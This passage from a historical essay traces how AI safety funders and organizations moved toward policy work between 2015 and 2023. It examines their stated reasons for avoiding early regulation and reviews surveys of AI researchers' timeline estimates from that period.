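In June 2017, 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, published Brundage's *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*. It later updated parts of the guide. Brundage estimated that less than 10% of work on AI policy dealt with the highly capable systems that people might build in the future. His nearly complete list of places to do such research has only eight entries, three of them AI companies or their research groups.

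He advised people with research experience to do research first, because there were few good proposals to advocate. He expected it to be years before putting long-term policy into practice became critical. In the meantime, he told readers to prepare by taking internships in Congress or the White House, meeting people, and aiming over time for senior jobs in governments and AI companies. He also told them to critically evaluate the 2016 White House report's claim that the right policies were the same whatever one believed about the long term. Someone who followed this advice would not have lobbied officials in 2017 but might have held a government post by 2023.

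Dafoe's group grew in the same way. He moved his research to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), where Open Philanthropy gave him about $430,000 more in 2018, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) recommended a further $276,000. According to the proposal in FLI's *Governance of AI Programme*, the need for new institutions to manage general AI had "so far inspired very little academic work". The programme became the Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI.

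The biggest change came in January 2019, when Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington. That was $11 million a year, more than seven times what Farquhar estimated the whole field spent on strategy in 2016. Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected* put Open Philanthropy's total giving on AI risk by then at just over $110 million, so about half went to a single policy organization.

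CSET was much closer to government than anything the safety organizations had built before. Jason Matheny, its director, had run the research agency of the US intelligence community, and his founding team included people from the CIA, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. According to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the team would brief officials, write reports with practical policy options, and train people for policy jobs.

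Several of the people involved had encountered the subject years earlier. Muehlhauser, who investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy, had previously run MIRI and read a draft of Altman's proposal for a regulator while there. Helen Toner, who became CSET's director of strategy, had investigated the UCLA grant at Open Philanthropy and then studied Chinese AI in Beijing as an affiliate of Dafoe's center.

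Even so, CSET offered nonpartisan analysis, mostly about AI and national security, and did not lobby. Many of the officials it advised had no particular interest in superintelligence. Open Philanthropy worried that CSET might draw attention to AI and so lead to premature regulation, but was reassured that CSET's staff shared its caution.

The number of other grants grew too. Muehlhauser's list for 2015–2020 includes 22 grants that he judged to be more than 90% for AI governance. Open Philanthropy made none in 2015, one in 2016, three each in 2017 and 2018, one in 2019 (to CSET) and 14 in 2020. The 2016 grant supported Robin Hanson, the economist who had argued against Bostrom's intelligence explosion. By 2020 the recipients included GovAI, the RAND Corporation, several Washington think tanks, and students on scholarships. The count does not reflect the size of the grants, and Muehlhauser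 called his percentages guesses.

In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $8 million and then $38.9 million, bringing its total support for the center to more than $100 million. CSET had over 50 full-time staff by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. In March 2022 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, one of Washington's oldest think tanks, received about $598,000 for a project on international AI governance, according to Longterm Wiki's *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace — AI Governance Research (2022)*. All of this happened before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

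### Absent, small or delayed

Between 2015 and 2017, almost no one called for binding rules on advanced AI. Altman did so once in writing and Musk did so more vaguely, but neither spoke for a safety organization. Spending on strategy was small, fell as a share of the total, and went to research. The autonomous weapons campaign did seek policy changes, but on a different issue.

Over the longer period, the turn to policy is better described as delayed, because money and staff moved into policy years before organizations changed their public positions. The field trained people in governance from 2017, and from 2019 it paid dozens of them to work alongside the US government. But most of them were there to advise, and their main funder still feared early regulation. FLI went further than the other organizations before ChatGPT by appealing to European lawmakers in 2020 and 2022.

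This may not have been one continuous movement. A single funder, Open Philanthropy, paid for most of the growth, and without its grant to CSET, the record for 2019 would look much like that for 2017. The think tanks it supported also had their own reasons to study AI, such as competition with China, so their growth is only partial evidence of what safety organizations wanted.

The early hiring limits how much of the 2023 push for rules can be credited to ChatGPT. The organizations behind that push could draw on people who had spent several years learning how government worked, because a funder had begun paying for that when the public was hardly thinking about AI. Almost no such people were available in 2016, when OSTP asked for advice.

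## The reasons safety organizations gave for holding back

The shortage of policy staff was partly a choice, and several of the people who made it said at the time that early regulation would do harm, that nobody yet knew what to ask for, that alarm would turn AI researchers against safety work, and that there were too few people to do policy well. If they held back because they thought advanced AI was far off, these reasons should look much weaker to someone who expects it within a few years. It also matters whether the reasons justified not supporting the plan Sam Altman published in March 2015, which was a definite proposal.

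### Fear of bad rules

Holden Karnofsky made the fullest case against early regulation in May 2016, in a post on why Open Philanthropy would make AI risk a major priority that year. His concern was transformative AI, which *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) defines roughly as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

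He thought that regulating AI at that point "would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive". Rules might slow down systems that he thought posed few risks and did a lot of good, or they might drive research underground or abroad. He also feared that publicity would lead to regulation. Even a grant for policy research could do damage, on this view, because people paid to study the misuse of AI would have an incentive to attract as much attention as possible to their subject. The press would exaggerate, as he believed it already had, and officials might then act on the exaggeration.

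Karnofsky still saw a role for Open Philanthropy in policy. He thought premature regulation was already a real risk, so he was interested in funding institutions that could give credible public advice on whether and when government should step in. He would have considered this worthwhile even if all they did for years was argue against government action. He was also open to policy work in general, and compared the slow building of a field around AI risk with Open Philanthropy's patient support for groups working on immigration and macroeconomic policy. The difference was presumably that Open Philanthropy knew which way it wanted immigration policy to move, but did not yet know this for AI.

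The argument about harm would weaken if advanced AI were close, because it relies on existing systems being fairly safe. A rule that slows harmless translation software for decades does more harm than good, but the same delay might be very valuable just before a dangerous system arrives. The worry about driving research abroad would, if anything, get stronger, since a rival would gain more from taking the lead at that point.

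But Karnofsky himself gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, and he called a window of that length "urgent" for a philanthropist because new fields take so long to grow. That urgency led him to support research. He also expected that if transformative AI came very close, many people would be intensely aware of the risks and would work to reduce them. This expectation, much like Obama's confidence that later generations would figure it out, makes early campaigning look unnecessary as well as risky.

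Karnofsky had read a draft of Altman's plan, but he did not discuss it in the post. The plan's first stage largely avoided the harms he feared. It would have required a few companies to show a regulator what their most advanced systems could do, which would not have delayed medical software or given anyone much reason to move abroad. A Congress alarmed enough to take up the plan might have passed something much cruder, but Karnofsky gave no example of early warnings leading to bad rules for a new technology, and the early rules on recombinant DNA had done little lasting harm.

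Later events partly tested the claim about research moving abroad. When AI companies threatened to leave places that regulated them, Dario Amodei, by then the head of Anthropic, dismissed the threats as theater and a negotiating tactic. Leading companies already pay a great deal to stay in some of the most expensive cities in the United States. But Karnofsky's worry had some basis, because a company can keep its headquarters where it is and build its next data center in another country.

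### Not knowing what to ask for

MIRI cited uncertainty among experts when it advised the White House against broad regulation in 2016. Miles Brundage of FHI made a more general argument from uncertainty in a June 2017 interview, *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists* (Wiblin, 2017). He said the field knew better than before what it wanted to avoid, such as an arms race, but did not yet have "anything super actionable". He thought AI policy was about where technical safety had been a few years earlier, when *Superintelligence* had described the problem but nobody had a concrete research agenda.

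Carrick Flynn, who managed FHI's AI strategy program and had led its recruitment, took this further in September 2017. Writing in a personal capacity, he told people who hoped to work on AI policy that most of them, including some extremely talented ones, could not yet contribute directly. His reasoning went as follows:

1. Putting policy into practice, which includes lobbying, communications and party politics, depends on strategy research, because you can't sensibly push for a law without knowing whether it would help.
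2. Strategy research was stuck because its main questions were vague and depended on one another. For example, a policy might help if AI improved gradually and do harm if it improved in a sudden jump, and nobody had even a good list of the possible scenarios.
3. Sorting this out required what Flynn called "disentanglement research", meaning work in an area so new that people have not settled on its concepts, questions or methods. He considered Bostrom excellent at it and said that he himself had tried and failed. He thought the talent was rare, and the only good sign of it he knew was a record of having done such work before.
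4. Once a few people had made the questions clearer, ordinary researchers could answer them. Policy recommendations would follow, and then a large number of people could get to work on carrying them out.

Until then, Flynn reported, the community widely agreed that it was important not to propose concrete policies too early, apart from a few safe ones. He said nobody knew, for example, whether intellectual property law for machine learning should be tighter or looser, whether there should be a national AI laboratory, or whether the makers of AI systems should be liable for accidents even when they have not been careless. He thought mistakes would be hard to undo, because it is difficult to win a law that is the exact opposite of one you have just lobbied for, and an arms race is much easier to start than to stop.

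Flynn had also heard thoughtful people argue, tentatively, that antitrust law and public attention to AI risk might be bad, and that invasive surveillance and weaker cybersecurity might be good. Open Philanthropy later used the term "sign uncertainty" for this kind of doubt about whether achieving a goal would make the world better or worse. It can greatly reduce the expected value of a campaign. If a law has a 55% chance of doing a certain amount of good and a 45% chance of doing an equal amount of harm, its expected value is only a tenth of the good it might do. A funder may well prefer to pay for research that improves those odds.

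Flynn was probably right about the agreement. Karnofsky, Muehlhauser, Brundage and Dafoe commented on his drafts and were well placed to correct him about what the field believed, though he warned that they did not necessarily endorse the result. He has since marked the piece as one he no longer endorses, so it is better evidence of opinion at FHI in 2017 than of his present views.

His safe recommendations were to fund safety research, commit to using AI for the common good, and avoid arms races. He tentatively added joint research projects between governments, located in neutral countries. Brundage replied that a big new project might leak information and politicize the issue. As one alternative, he suggested that governments give money and hardware to developers who allowed inspections. Brundage had told Wiblin about a similar arrangement, in which developers would have to accept safety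 monitoring to get access to the latest breakthroughs or computing power.

These ideas resemble Altman's plan, which combined reports to a regulator with research money for groups that complied, so the field did have policies to ask for. But Flynn's claim was that nobody could be confident that any particular proposal would help, and Altman's plan does not refute that. Even a reporting requirement could backfire, because a government that learned how powerful AI was becoming might decide to race for it. This is why Brundage was wary of governments taking the lead.

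Flynn's argument is weaker when applied to Altman's plan, because a reporting requirement is partly a way to gain the understanding that Flynn thought should come before policy. Officials, and perhaps researchers, would have learned how fast AI was improving and who was ahead, which strategists needed to know. The requirement would also have been easier to repeal than most laws, since few people would have come to depend on it.

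Several readers objected to Flynn's advice soon after he gave it. One, who claimed an inside view of Washington, argued that uncertainty about AI might never be resolved, and that if careful people kept quiet, less careful people would write the policies. China had published a national AI strategy that summer, and Washington think tanks were starting AI programs. This reader thought people who gave advice early would be taken more seriously later and could learn from their mistakes while those mistakes still did little harm. Another reader doubted that research would ever make the goals clear enough and suggested starting with small steps and learning from the results. A third compared governments to the medical establishment, writing that an insider could refute in minutes most of what ten clever outsiders theorized about it. Strategists might therefore learn more by working inside such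 institutions, even on less important problems.

Later events mostly support these critics. *AI Governance*, FHI's research agenda, was meant to cover all the questions that might prove pivotal. It was useful to new researchers, but no one could learn from it what to ask a legislature for. In 2021 Muehlhauser reported that he had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field. They had reached very little consensus on which ones would do more good than harm, and perhaps less than a few years earlier. They could not agree on whether slower AI progress would be safer. In 2023 he published 12 policy goals for the United States that he tentatively supported, saying that much had changed. Four years of strategy research had not resolved Flynn's bottleneck, and two more years of the same research are unlikely to have done so without help from outside events.

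Short timelines would have made it riskier to wait for answers to Flynn's questions, without making the questions any easier to answer. Flynn recognized this, warning that there might be only a very narrow window for a massive effort and urging people to get into influential positions beforehand. His uncertainty was a good reason to doubt any particular law, whenever it was proposed, but it justified silence only if there was plenty of time.

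### Keeping AI researchers on side

Karnofsky worried about how publicity would affect researchers as well as officials. He wrote that if warnings about AI seemed likely to bring regulation, many researchers who opposed regulation might become hostile to discussing the risks at all. That hostility would have hurt safety organizations. Few of their staff had much experience in mainstream machine learning, so they needed established researchers to work on the technical problems and lend the subject some respectability.

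At the end of 2017, an independent analyst who advised donors on AI safety groups spelled out the argument. Governments consult experts when they make policy on technical subjects, so no useful rule would pass until leading AI researchers agreed that it was needed. Campaigning for rules before then would look like ignorant opposition to genetically modified food or nuclear power, and might split people into hostile camps, as had happened over climate change. It could also make AI less safe, because researchers who saw safety law as a burden to evade would be harder to persuade to take extra precautions voluntarily. The only field the analyst could think of where scientists were fairly happy with strict safety rules was nuclear power, where many of the people who first raised concerns were scientists themselves.

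In the spring of 2016, Open Philanthropy's staff talked to AI researchers and met fewer strong skeptics than they had expected. They had asked 35 researchers for a conversation, making a particular effort to find skeptics, and 25 agreed. About three quarters were tenure-track academics or senior researchers at companies. Most had not thought much about the risks but seemed generally supportive of Open Philanthropy's goals. The conversations may overstate the support, since a few prominent researchers whom the staff suspected of being highly skeptical declined to talk. The researchers were also reacting to a plan to fund research, and might have been less supportive of a plan for a regulator.

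Better evidence comes from the people who did ask for rules. In October 2014 Musk said he leaned toward government oversight, and researchers competed for his money the next year. Altman called for a new regulatory agency in March 2015, and by December he had helped recruit one of Google's leading researchers to OpenAI. FLI campaigned for a binding ban on autonomous weapons that summer, and the research leaders of several major laboratories still endorsed its principles in 2017. Musk and Altman had money and jobs to offer, and FLI's ban would have restricted armies, not the researchers' own work on general AI. Even so, these cases suggest that people could ask for rules without losing researchers' cooperation. The AAAI, the researchers' own society, had itself asked the White House for more law than MIRI did.

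Brundage worried less about alarmism than Karnofsky did. He told Wiblin that people could discredit their cause by sounding too alarmist, but that the press would print pictures of the Terminator whatever they did, and that failing to act was also risky. This is a good reply to the fear of publicity, because Musk and Hawking had already made the danger famous by 2016, and safety organizations could not make newspapers report it more carefully by keeping quiet about policy.

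It is unclear whether this reason would weaken if advanced AI were close. The people building it would matter more, so offending them would do more harm. But there would be less time to win them over, and their voluntary caution would be less reliable if their employers were competing to build it first. The reason depends much more on what researchers believe about the risk. Once enough leading researchers are worried, people who call for regulation are no longer opposing the whole profession, and AI starts to resemble nuclear power, the analyst's exception. In 2023, prominent AI researchers were signing public warnings about extinction, which could have removed this obstacle even if nobody at a safety organization had changed their mind about when advanced AI would arrive.

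### Too few people to do the work

Wiblin told Brundage in 2017 that he often met very smart people interested in AI policy, but that he could think of few groups that were hiring. Brundage named a few university centers, recommended jobs in neighboring fields, and mentioned one vacancy for a policy researcher at DeepMind. Existing groups were also short of managers. According to Flynn, FHI alone had four operations jobs to fill, and it could not easily take on more researchers without people to run things. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that Open Philanthropy was shorter of senior staff time than of money, and that he saw relatively few "shovel-ready" grants to make.

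This shortage tended to sustain itself. One of Flynn's reviewers complained that the field desperately needed new institutions for strategy work but could not know which ones to build until it had answered more of the basic questions. A researcher who was at FHI around 2019 later recalled dozens of topics that each deserved a whole organization but got about a fifth of one junior person's time. These included how to talk to the public about extinction risk and the growing quarrel between people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about catastrophe. The researcher expected the quarrel to get much worse once the subject became mainstream, but nobody had time to do anything about it. Senior staff were busy with arguably more valuable work, such as *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, which people at the United Nations later read.

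Funders had helped to create the shortage. An early review by Open Philanthropy listed technical research, research in law, ethics, economics and policy, and related education as things a philanthropist could fund, but it did not list advocacy. Dewey acknowledged that effective altruists had historically put less emphasis on strategic risks, meaning the danger that governments and other powerful actors would respond badly to advanced AI. Some groups that studied strategy had very little money. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which published prolifically on the subject, spent about $117,000 in 2017, the year Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI.

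CSET's founding team in 2019 included former officials, which suggests that money could have bought a good deal of expertise earlier. But Jason Matheny, who led CSET, was still in government in 2016, and a funder can't always find someone of that standing when it wants one. The shortage of expertise in 2016 was real. A funder that had made policy a priority in 2015 could probably have reduced it by 2017, but not by the time OSTP asked for advice.

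If the field had expected advanced AI soon, the shortage would have been worse, because there would have been less time to train anyone. Someone who thinks there are 20 years left can pay for doctorates and internships, but someone who thinks there are five would do better to hire experienced lobbyists. The field's preference for training is therefore consistent with its long timelines, but also with the belief that nobody yet knew what to lobby for.

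Making a proposal took little effort; Altman published his plan in a blog post. MIRI, FHI and FLI all had time to write OSTP an answer of up to 2,000 words. A shortage of people explains why none of them ran a campaign in Congress, but not why MIRI used its answer to recommend against broad regulation, or why nobody suggested, even in a paragraph, that companies report to the government.

### The criticism since 2023

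In the 2023 online debate about why the field had been so unprepared, some participants recalled that people had also neglected policy because many expected a small group, perhaps in somebody's basement, to make a breakthrough and build an AI that would improve itself to superintelligence very quickly. Regulation offers little protection against this, because inspectors would not know where to look and the public would have no time to react. The belief was about who would build advanced AI and how suddenly, so anyone who held it would have neglected policy even if they expected advanced AI soon. Altman thought a well-funded group was the more likely builder, which is one reason he expected regulation to work.

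Other participants warned against judging the field in hindsight. It had many possible futures to prepare for, and for years there had been little sign that voters would ever care about AI as much as they did about health care or the economy. This is a fair defense of failing to foresee ChatGPT, but it is less convincing as a defense of having no proposals ready, because officials had asked for proposals in 2016, when voters were hardly thinking about AI.

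The sharpest criticism came from people who had tried lobbying. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group, wanted the government to license the most advanced AI systems. Its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional aides in two years before it ran out of money and closed in 2025. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran it, counted about three researchers for every advocate in US AI governance and thought the ratio should be reversed. He thought people already understood that AI companies had bad incentives, but that the political effort to change them was missing. A former colleague estimated that advocacy received less than 3% of AI safety funding, and complained that many funders were acting as if transformative AI were still decades away.

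These critics had an interest in blaming funders, and the colleague admitted that CAIP had made serious mistakes. It hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them, and lost two of its founding team early. Green-Lowe also partly accepted the case for caution in 2016. He agreed that radical uncertainty is appropriate at the very beginning of a field, and said it might have been premature for Gregor Mendel, the founder of genetics, to argue for biodiversity laws when people still disputed what made species different. But he complained that funders still thought like beginners in 2025.

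The head of CeSIA, a French think tank, made a similar complaint about international policy in 2026. About ten civil society groups, most of which had signed a call for international limits on AI, drafted a joint submission to an international consultation. They named no specific risk in it, for fear that officials who disagreed would dismiss the whole document. CeSIA pushed to name the risks, then declined to sign and sent its own submission. By 2026 many people in the field thought advanced AI was only a few years off, but some of them were still wary of saying so to officials, so their caution can't have come from long timelines alone.

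### The case for the early caution

Some of what safety organizations feared in 2016 did happen to later advocates. Tech Policy Press' *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy* describes how advocates convinced some decision-makers that the risk of AI helping people make biological weapons was urgent. These advocates lost credibility when evidence then suggested that the risk from existing systems was limited. People who warn of a risk early can appear to have been wrong about it. It is also hard to win support for a rule about future technology, because burdens such as paperwork come immediately, while the benefits come later and may go unnoticed. Both problems would have been worse in 2016, when an advocate had no advanced system to point to and might have spent years explaining why nothing had happened yet.

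The fear that advocacy would backfire has also persisted, though conditions have changed since 2016. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* warns that governments may regulate AI for reasons unrelated to extinction, which could make it harder to pass rules that would prevent extinction. Governments that hear about a dangerous technology may also race to invest in it. The head of CeSIA wants much more advocacy but accepts that raising alarm without making concrete demands can push people into starting new AI companies.

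The alarm of 2014 and 2015 led to the founding of OpenAI but to no legislation, which supports Karnofsky's view that publicity could do harm. However, the publicity came from Musk, Hawking and a best-selling book, and safety organizations could not have prevented much of it. They could have made concrete policy demands but chose not to.

Muehlhauser has defended Open Philanthropy's choices on more practical grounds. Posting as lukeprog (2024) in *lukeprog's Quick takes*, he wrote that it had limited funding, staff and knowledge, and that many useful activities were impossible for it or did not suit its strengths. American charity law partly supports this defense, since foundations often cannot give to groups whose main work is lobbying. But it excuses only one funder, not the whole field, since Musk could have paid for lobbyists with his own money.

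A better defense is that safety organizations were right to be cautious about rules but applied that caution too widely. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends avoiding overregulation in the short term while building up the government's capacity to act, and argues that some policies would reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation. Most of what Karnofsky and Flynn wrote is compatible with this strategy, because both objected to committing the government too early to rules it might regret. In 2016 the White House asked companies to voluntarily keep it informed about milestones they expected to reach soon. Making those reports compulsory would have been a modest request and would have left open nearly all the questions Flynn wanted to answer first.

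## What people believed about timelines in 2015–2017 and in 2023

Flynn's advice to finish the research before proposing policies made sense only if there was time to finish it, and most people who followed AI in 2016 thought there was. The White House expected general AI to be at least decades away, but that describes only the middle of an estimate. The middle date, the chance of early arrival and the number of people who hold an estimate can change separately, and all three changed between 2016 and 2023. The most visible change was in how many prominent researchers would give a short timeline in public.

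### Surveys of AI researchers before 2018

The survey that the White House cited was already about three years old. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of four groups in 2012 and 2013, which 170 of 549 people answered. The median answers were 2022 for a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. To count as HLMI, a machine needed only to match a typical person at most professions.

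The sample leaned toward enthusiasts. The largest group of replies, 72, came from people at two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence, a small specialty whose members want to build such machines. Only 29 came from the 100 most-cited AI researchers, whose median date for a 50% chance was 2050, ten years later than the conference group's. The two groups hardly differed on the median date for a 10% chance, which was 2022 for the conference group and 2024 for the most-cited researchers.

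Toby Walsh, a computer scientist in Sydney, suspected that ordinary specialists would be more cautious than the people Müller and Bostrom had surveyed. In early 2017, he put the same question to 200 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and more than 500 readers of a news website (Walsh 2017, *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*). The median date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2061 among the AI experts, 2065 among the robotics experts and 2039 among the readers. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had given dates much closer to the readers' than to the specialists'.

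Walsh also reports a March 2016 poll by Oren Etzioni, who opened the White House workshop in Seattle two months later. Etzioni asked fellows of the AAAI, the AI researchers' society, when people would achieve superintelligence. Of the 80 who replied, none chose "in the next 10 years", 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Superintelligence is a higher bar than HLMI, and "more than 25 years" covers any date from 2042 onward. Still, when Etzioni told officials that there was ample time, he had recent evidence that eminent colleagues agreed with him.

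The most thorough survey of the period, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), took place in May and June 2016, during the White House workshops. It went to everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 people, or 21%, responded. FHI, FLI and Open Philanthropy supported the work, so safety organizations were helping to pay for research on AI timelines. The results came out in May 2017, after Obama's officials had left office.

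Grace and colleagues used the stricter definition of HLMI, under which machines must do every task better than people. On average, respondents gave this a 50% chance within 45 years (by 2061) and a 10% chance within nine years (by 2025).

That 10% date is surprisingly early, since Walsh's AI experts gave 2035 for a less capable machine. Part of the reason may be that Walsh reported the median expert's answer, while Grace and colleagues averaged everyone's probabilities, so a minority who expected HLMI soon could make the date earlier. If one researcher in ten were certain that HLMI would arrive within nine years and the other nine ruled it out, the average would be 10%, although nobody would have given that answer. The typical expert of 2016 probably put the chance of HLMI within ten years somewhat below 10%, and a minority put it much higher.

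### How much the wording mattered

Grace and colleagues asked some of their respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. These respondents put a 50% chance 122 years away, compared with 45 years for the question about tasks. The answers should have been close, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

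The order of the questions may explain some of the gap. People who were asked about occupations first estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers could be automated, and then did the same for a job they expected to be among the last automated. After giving a distant date for that job, they could hardly give an earlier one for all jobs. If a few preceding questions can move an estimate by 77 years, the estimate was not very firm.

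Answers also varied by where respondents had studied as undergraduates. Those who had studied in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America gave it the same chance within 74 years. An American official who asked researchers educated in the United States would probably have heard some of the longest estimates in the field.

These surveys are good evidence of what researchers would say when asked, which is what an official or a donor would have heard. They are much weaker evidence of when advanced AI would arrive, or even of beliefs that anybody would act on. Karnofsky thought in 2016 that most respondents had answered off the cuff, without breaking the problem into parts. He also feared that they were overlooking how fast money and people were entering AI, which would make their dates too late.

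### The effect of AlphaGo

In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, in four games out of five. Go has too many possible positions for a computer to search them all, and some people had expected it to be one of the last things machines would master before general AI. If any event of the period should have shortened people's timelines, it was AlphaGo's win.

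The surveys do not show that it did. Walsh expected recent advances to have brought estimates forward since 2012, but his experts gave later dates than Müller and Bostrom's respondents. He surveyed different people, so this does not show that anyone had moved their estimate later. Grace and colleagues' respondents answered within months of the match, and two thirds of them said that progress had been faster in the second half of their careers than in the first. They still estimated that it would take 45 years for the chance of HLMI to reach 50%.

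One of their answers suggests why AlphaGo did not impress them more. They expected it to take about 18 years for a program to beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players had played. Lee had probably played about 50,000 games in his life, and AlphaGo about a hundred million against itself. A researcher could therefore admire the result and still think machines learned very inefficiently.

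No delayed effect appeared either. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed researchers again in late 2019, and their report, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), gives an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. Respondents who had also answered in 2016 moved their date from 2062 to 2076, but that group was small and the change was not statistically significant.

AlphaGo had more influence on some of the people already worried about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI contrasted it with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Deep Blue had mostly shown that a machine could play chess well with narrow tricks, while AlphaGo's designers had used fairly general learning methods. He concluded that existing methods would go further toward general AI than he had expected. Karnofsky thought it debatable whether the result should have surprised anyone, given how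 much money and hardware DeepMind had put into it.

### Karnofsky's one in ten

Karnofsky's estimate that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years mattered more than most, because he was deciding how to spend a lot of money. He relied less on surveys than on long conversations with three fairly junior researchers who were also his friends, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. The three researchers and three colleagues were drawing up a list of "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people can do but nobody had yet reproduced in a machine.

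The list of problems was shorter than Karnofsky might have feared. None clearly required many major breakthroughs or decades of trial and error, and several might have the same solution. He thought deep learning, the method of training large neural networks behind most recent progress, might be enough with one to three further advances of similar importance. The group's own estimates suggested a chance of 10% or more.

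He said he was moderately confident in the 10% figure and highly confident only that the chance was at least 1%. In a companion post for Open Philanthropy, he wrote that transformative AI was also "quite plausibly more than 100 years away". But he still thought it was more likely within 20 years than meat grown from stem cells competing with ordinary meat, to which he gave a chance of 5% or less over the same period.

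Karnofsky's estimate was not unusual, either. He gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, and the typical AI expert in Walsh's survey gave almost the same date for a 10% chance of HLMI a few months later. Transformative AI is also in most respects an easier standard to meet than HLMI. Karnofsky's 10% was a minimum, so he may privately have expected it sooner. On the public record, though, the largest funder of AI safety differed from ordinary researchers in treating a 10% chance as a reason to act.

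Karnofsky wrote that if the chance of transformative AI within 20 years had been negligible, AI risk would still have been one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas, but with a lower priority. He had also changed his mind because he gave up his earlier guess that AI experts had strong reasons for being unconcerned and had not bothered to explain them. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016), he attributed this to getting to know the field, seeing how people received *Superintelligence*, and hearing reports from FLI's conference in Puerto Rico.

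### What the change of view paid for

Karnofsky thought a shorter timeline strengthened the case for technical research in particular. He had long given weight to the argument that safety work done today would be useless because the AI that mattered would be built in a completely different way. That argument is persuasive if transformative AI is 80 years away. But if it might come within 20, its builders could well use descendants of today's methods, and research on those methods might help make it safe.

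The same reasoning influenced which technical research he preferred. According to a summary of Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016), its reviewers agreed that MIRI's mathematical work was unlikely to be useful if transformative AI came through deep learning within 20 years. This was one reason Open Philanthropy gave MIRI only $500,000 that year.

Karnofsky's plans for 2016 had four main parts, none of which was advocacy: grants to existing groups, technical research on preventing accidents, independent analysis of policy, and "pipeline building", which meant training more people who understood both machine learning and its risks. The large grants to OpenAI, MIRI and university groups followed over the next year or so. In 2018 Open Philanthropy committed about $1,245,000 over five years to seven doctoral students in machine learning, whom it chose from more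 than 180 applicants. AI Impacts, which helped run the 2016 survey of researchers, received $32,000, according to Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts* (2017).

A five-year training program suits someone who expects to have about 20 years, but it would be an odd choice for someone who expects to have three.

### Musk's private estimate

On February 19, 2016, a few weeks after DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten a professional Go player, Elon Musk emailed his OpenAI co-founders about the chance of DeepMind "creating a deep mind". He wrote that it might not pass 50% within two to three years, "but it likely moves past 10%". He did not define a deep mind, but he presumably meant something like general AI. If so, his timeline was far shorter than the median in any survey of the time.

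Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, replied the same day that nobody could build AI yet "because we lack key ideas", and listed problems that researchers would have to solve first. Musk proposed hiring the best people in the world and giving them a strong sense of urgency. He did not mention government in the email, though he asked state governors for regulation the following year.

Musk's estimate could have little influence on other people's, because the public did not see it until his lawsuit against OpenAI eight years later. He publicly called AI a grave danger but rarely gave a date that officials could use for planning.

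### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

In October 2017, Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that nobody should expect a moment when the field would agree that general AI was close. The essay begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke slowly entered the room. Students reported the smoke 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who ignored it.

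Yudkowsky attributes this to people's fear of looking foolish in a group. Each person keeps a calm face while checking how the others react, so everyone sees only calm faces. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody needs to be embarrassed to leave. He thought AI would produce warning signs but no equivalent of a fire alarm, because after any advance someone could argue that the task had turned out to be easier than people thought.

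He also argued that an expert's feeling that something is 50 years away is nearly worthless as a warning, because experts who cannot yet see how to do something feel much the same whether it is two years away or 50. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one.

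Yudkowsky had tested this at a conference where a panel of well-known AI researchers agreed that general AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive feat they were very confident nobody could achieve in the next two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. He concluded that their confidence about the distant future did not come from any model of how the field would progress.

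Yudkowsky's historical examples prove less than they seem to, because he chose technologies that did arrive. For 60 years people had been saying that general AI was decades away, and he acknowledged that they had been right. One reader objected that seeing no sign of strong AI was still weak evidence that it was not near. The essay is more convincing as a warning against waiting for agreement than as a reason to expect AI soon, and he gave no date.

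He wanted people to immediately start technical work on making general AI safe, and he did not ask his readers to approach governments. Even the most urgent essay of the period, which MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) recommended to its supporters, called for research.

### What had changed by October 2023

Researchers' timeline estimates changed little between 2016 and 2022, then changed a lot in about a year. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) repeated the 2016 questions in October 2023 and heard from 2,778 researchers, about 15% of those they contacted. The previous survey, in 2022, took place before ChatGPT was released.

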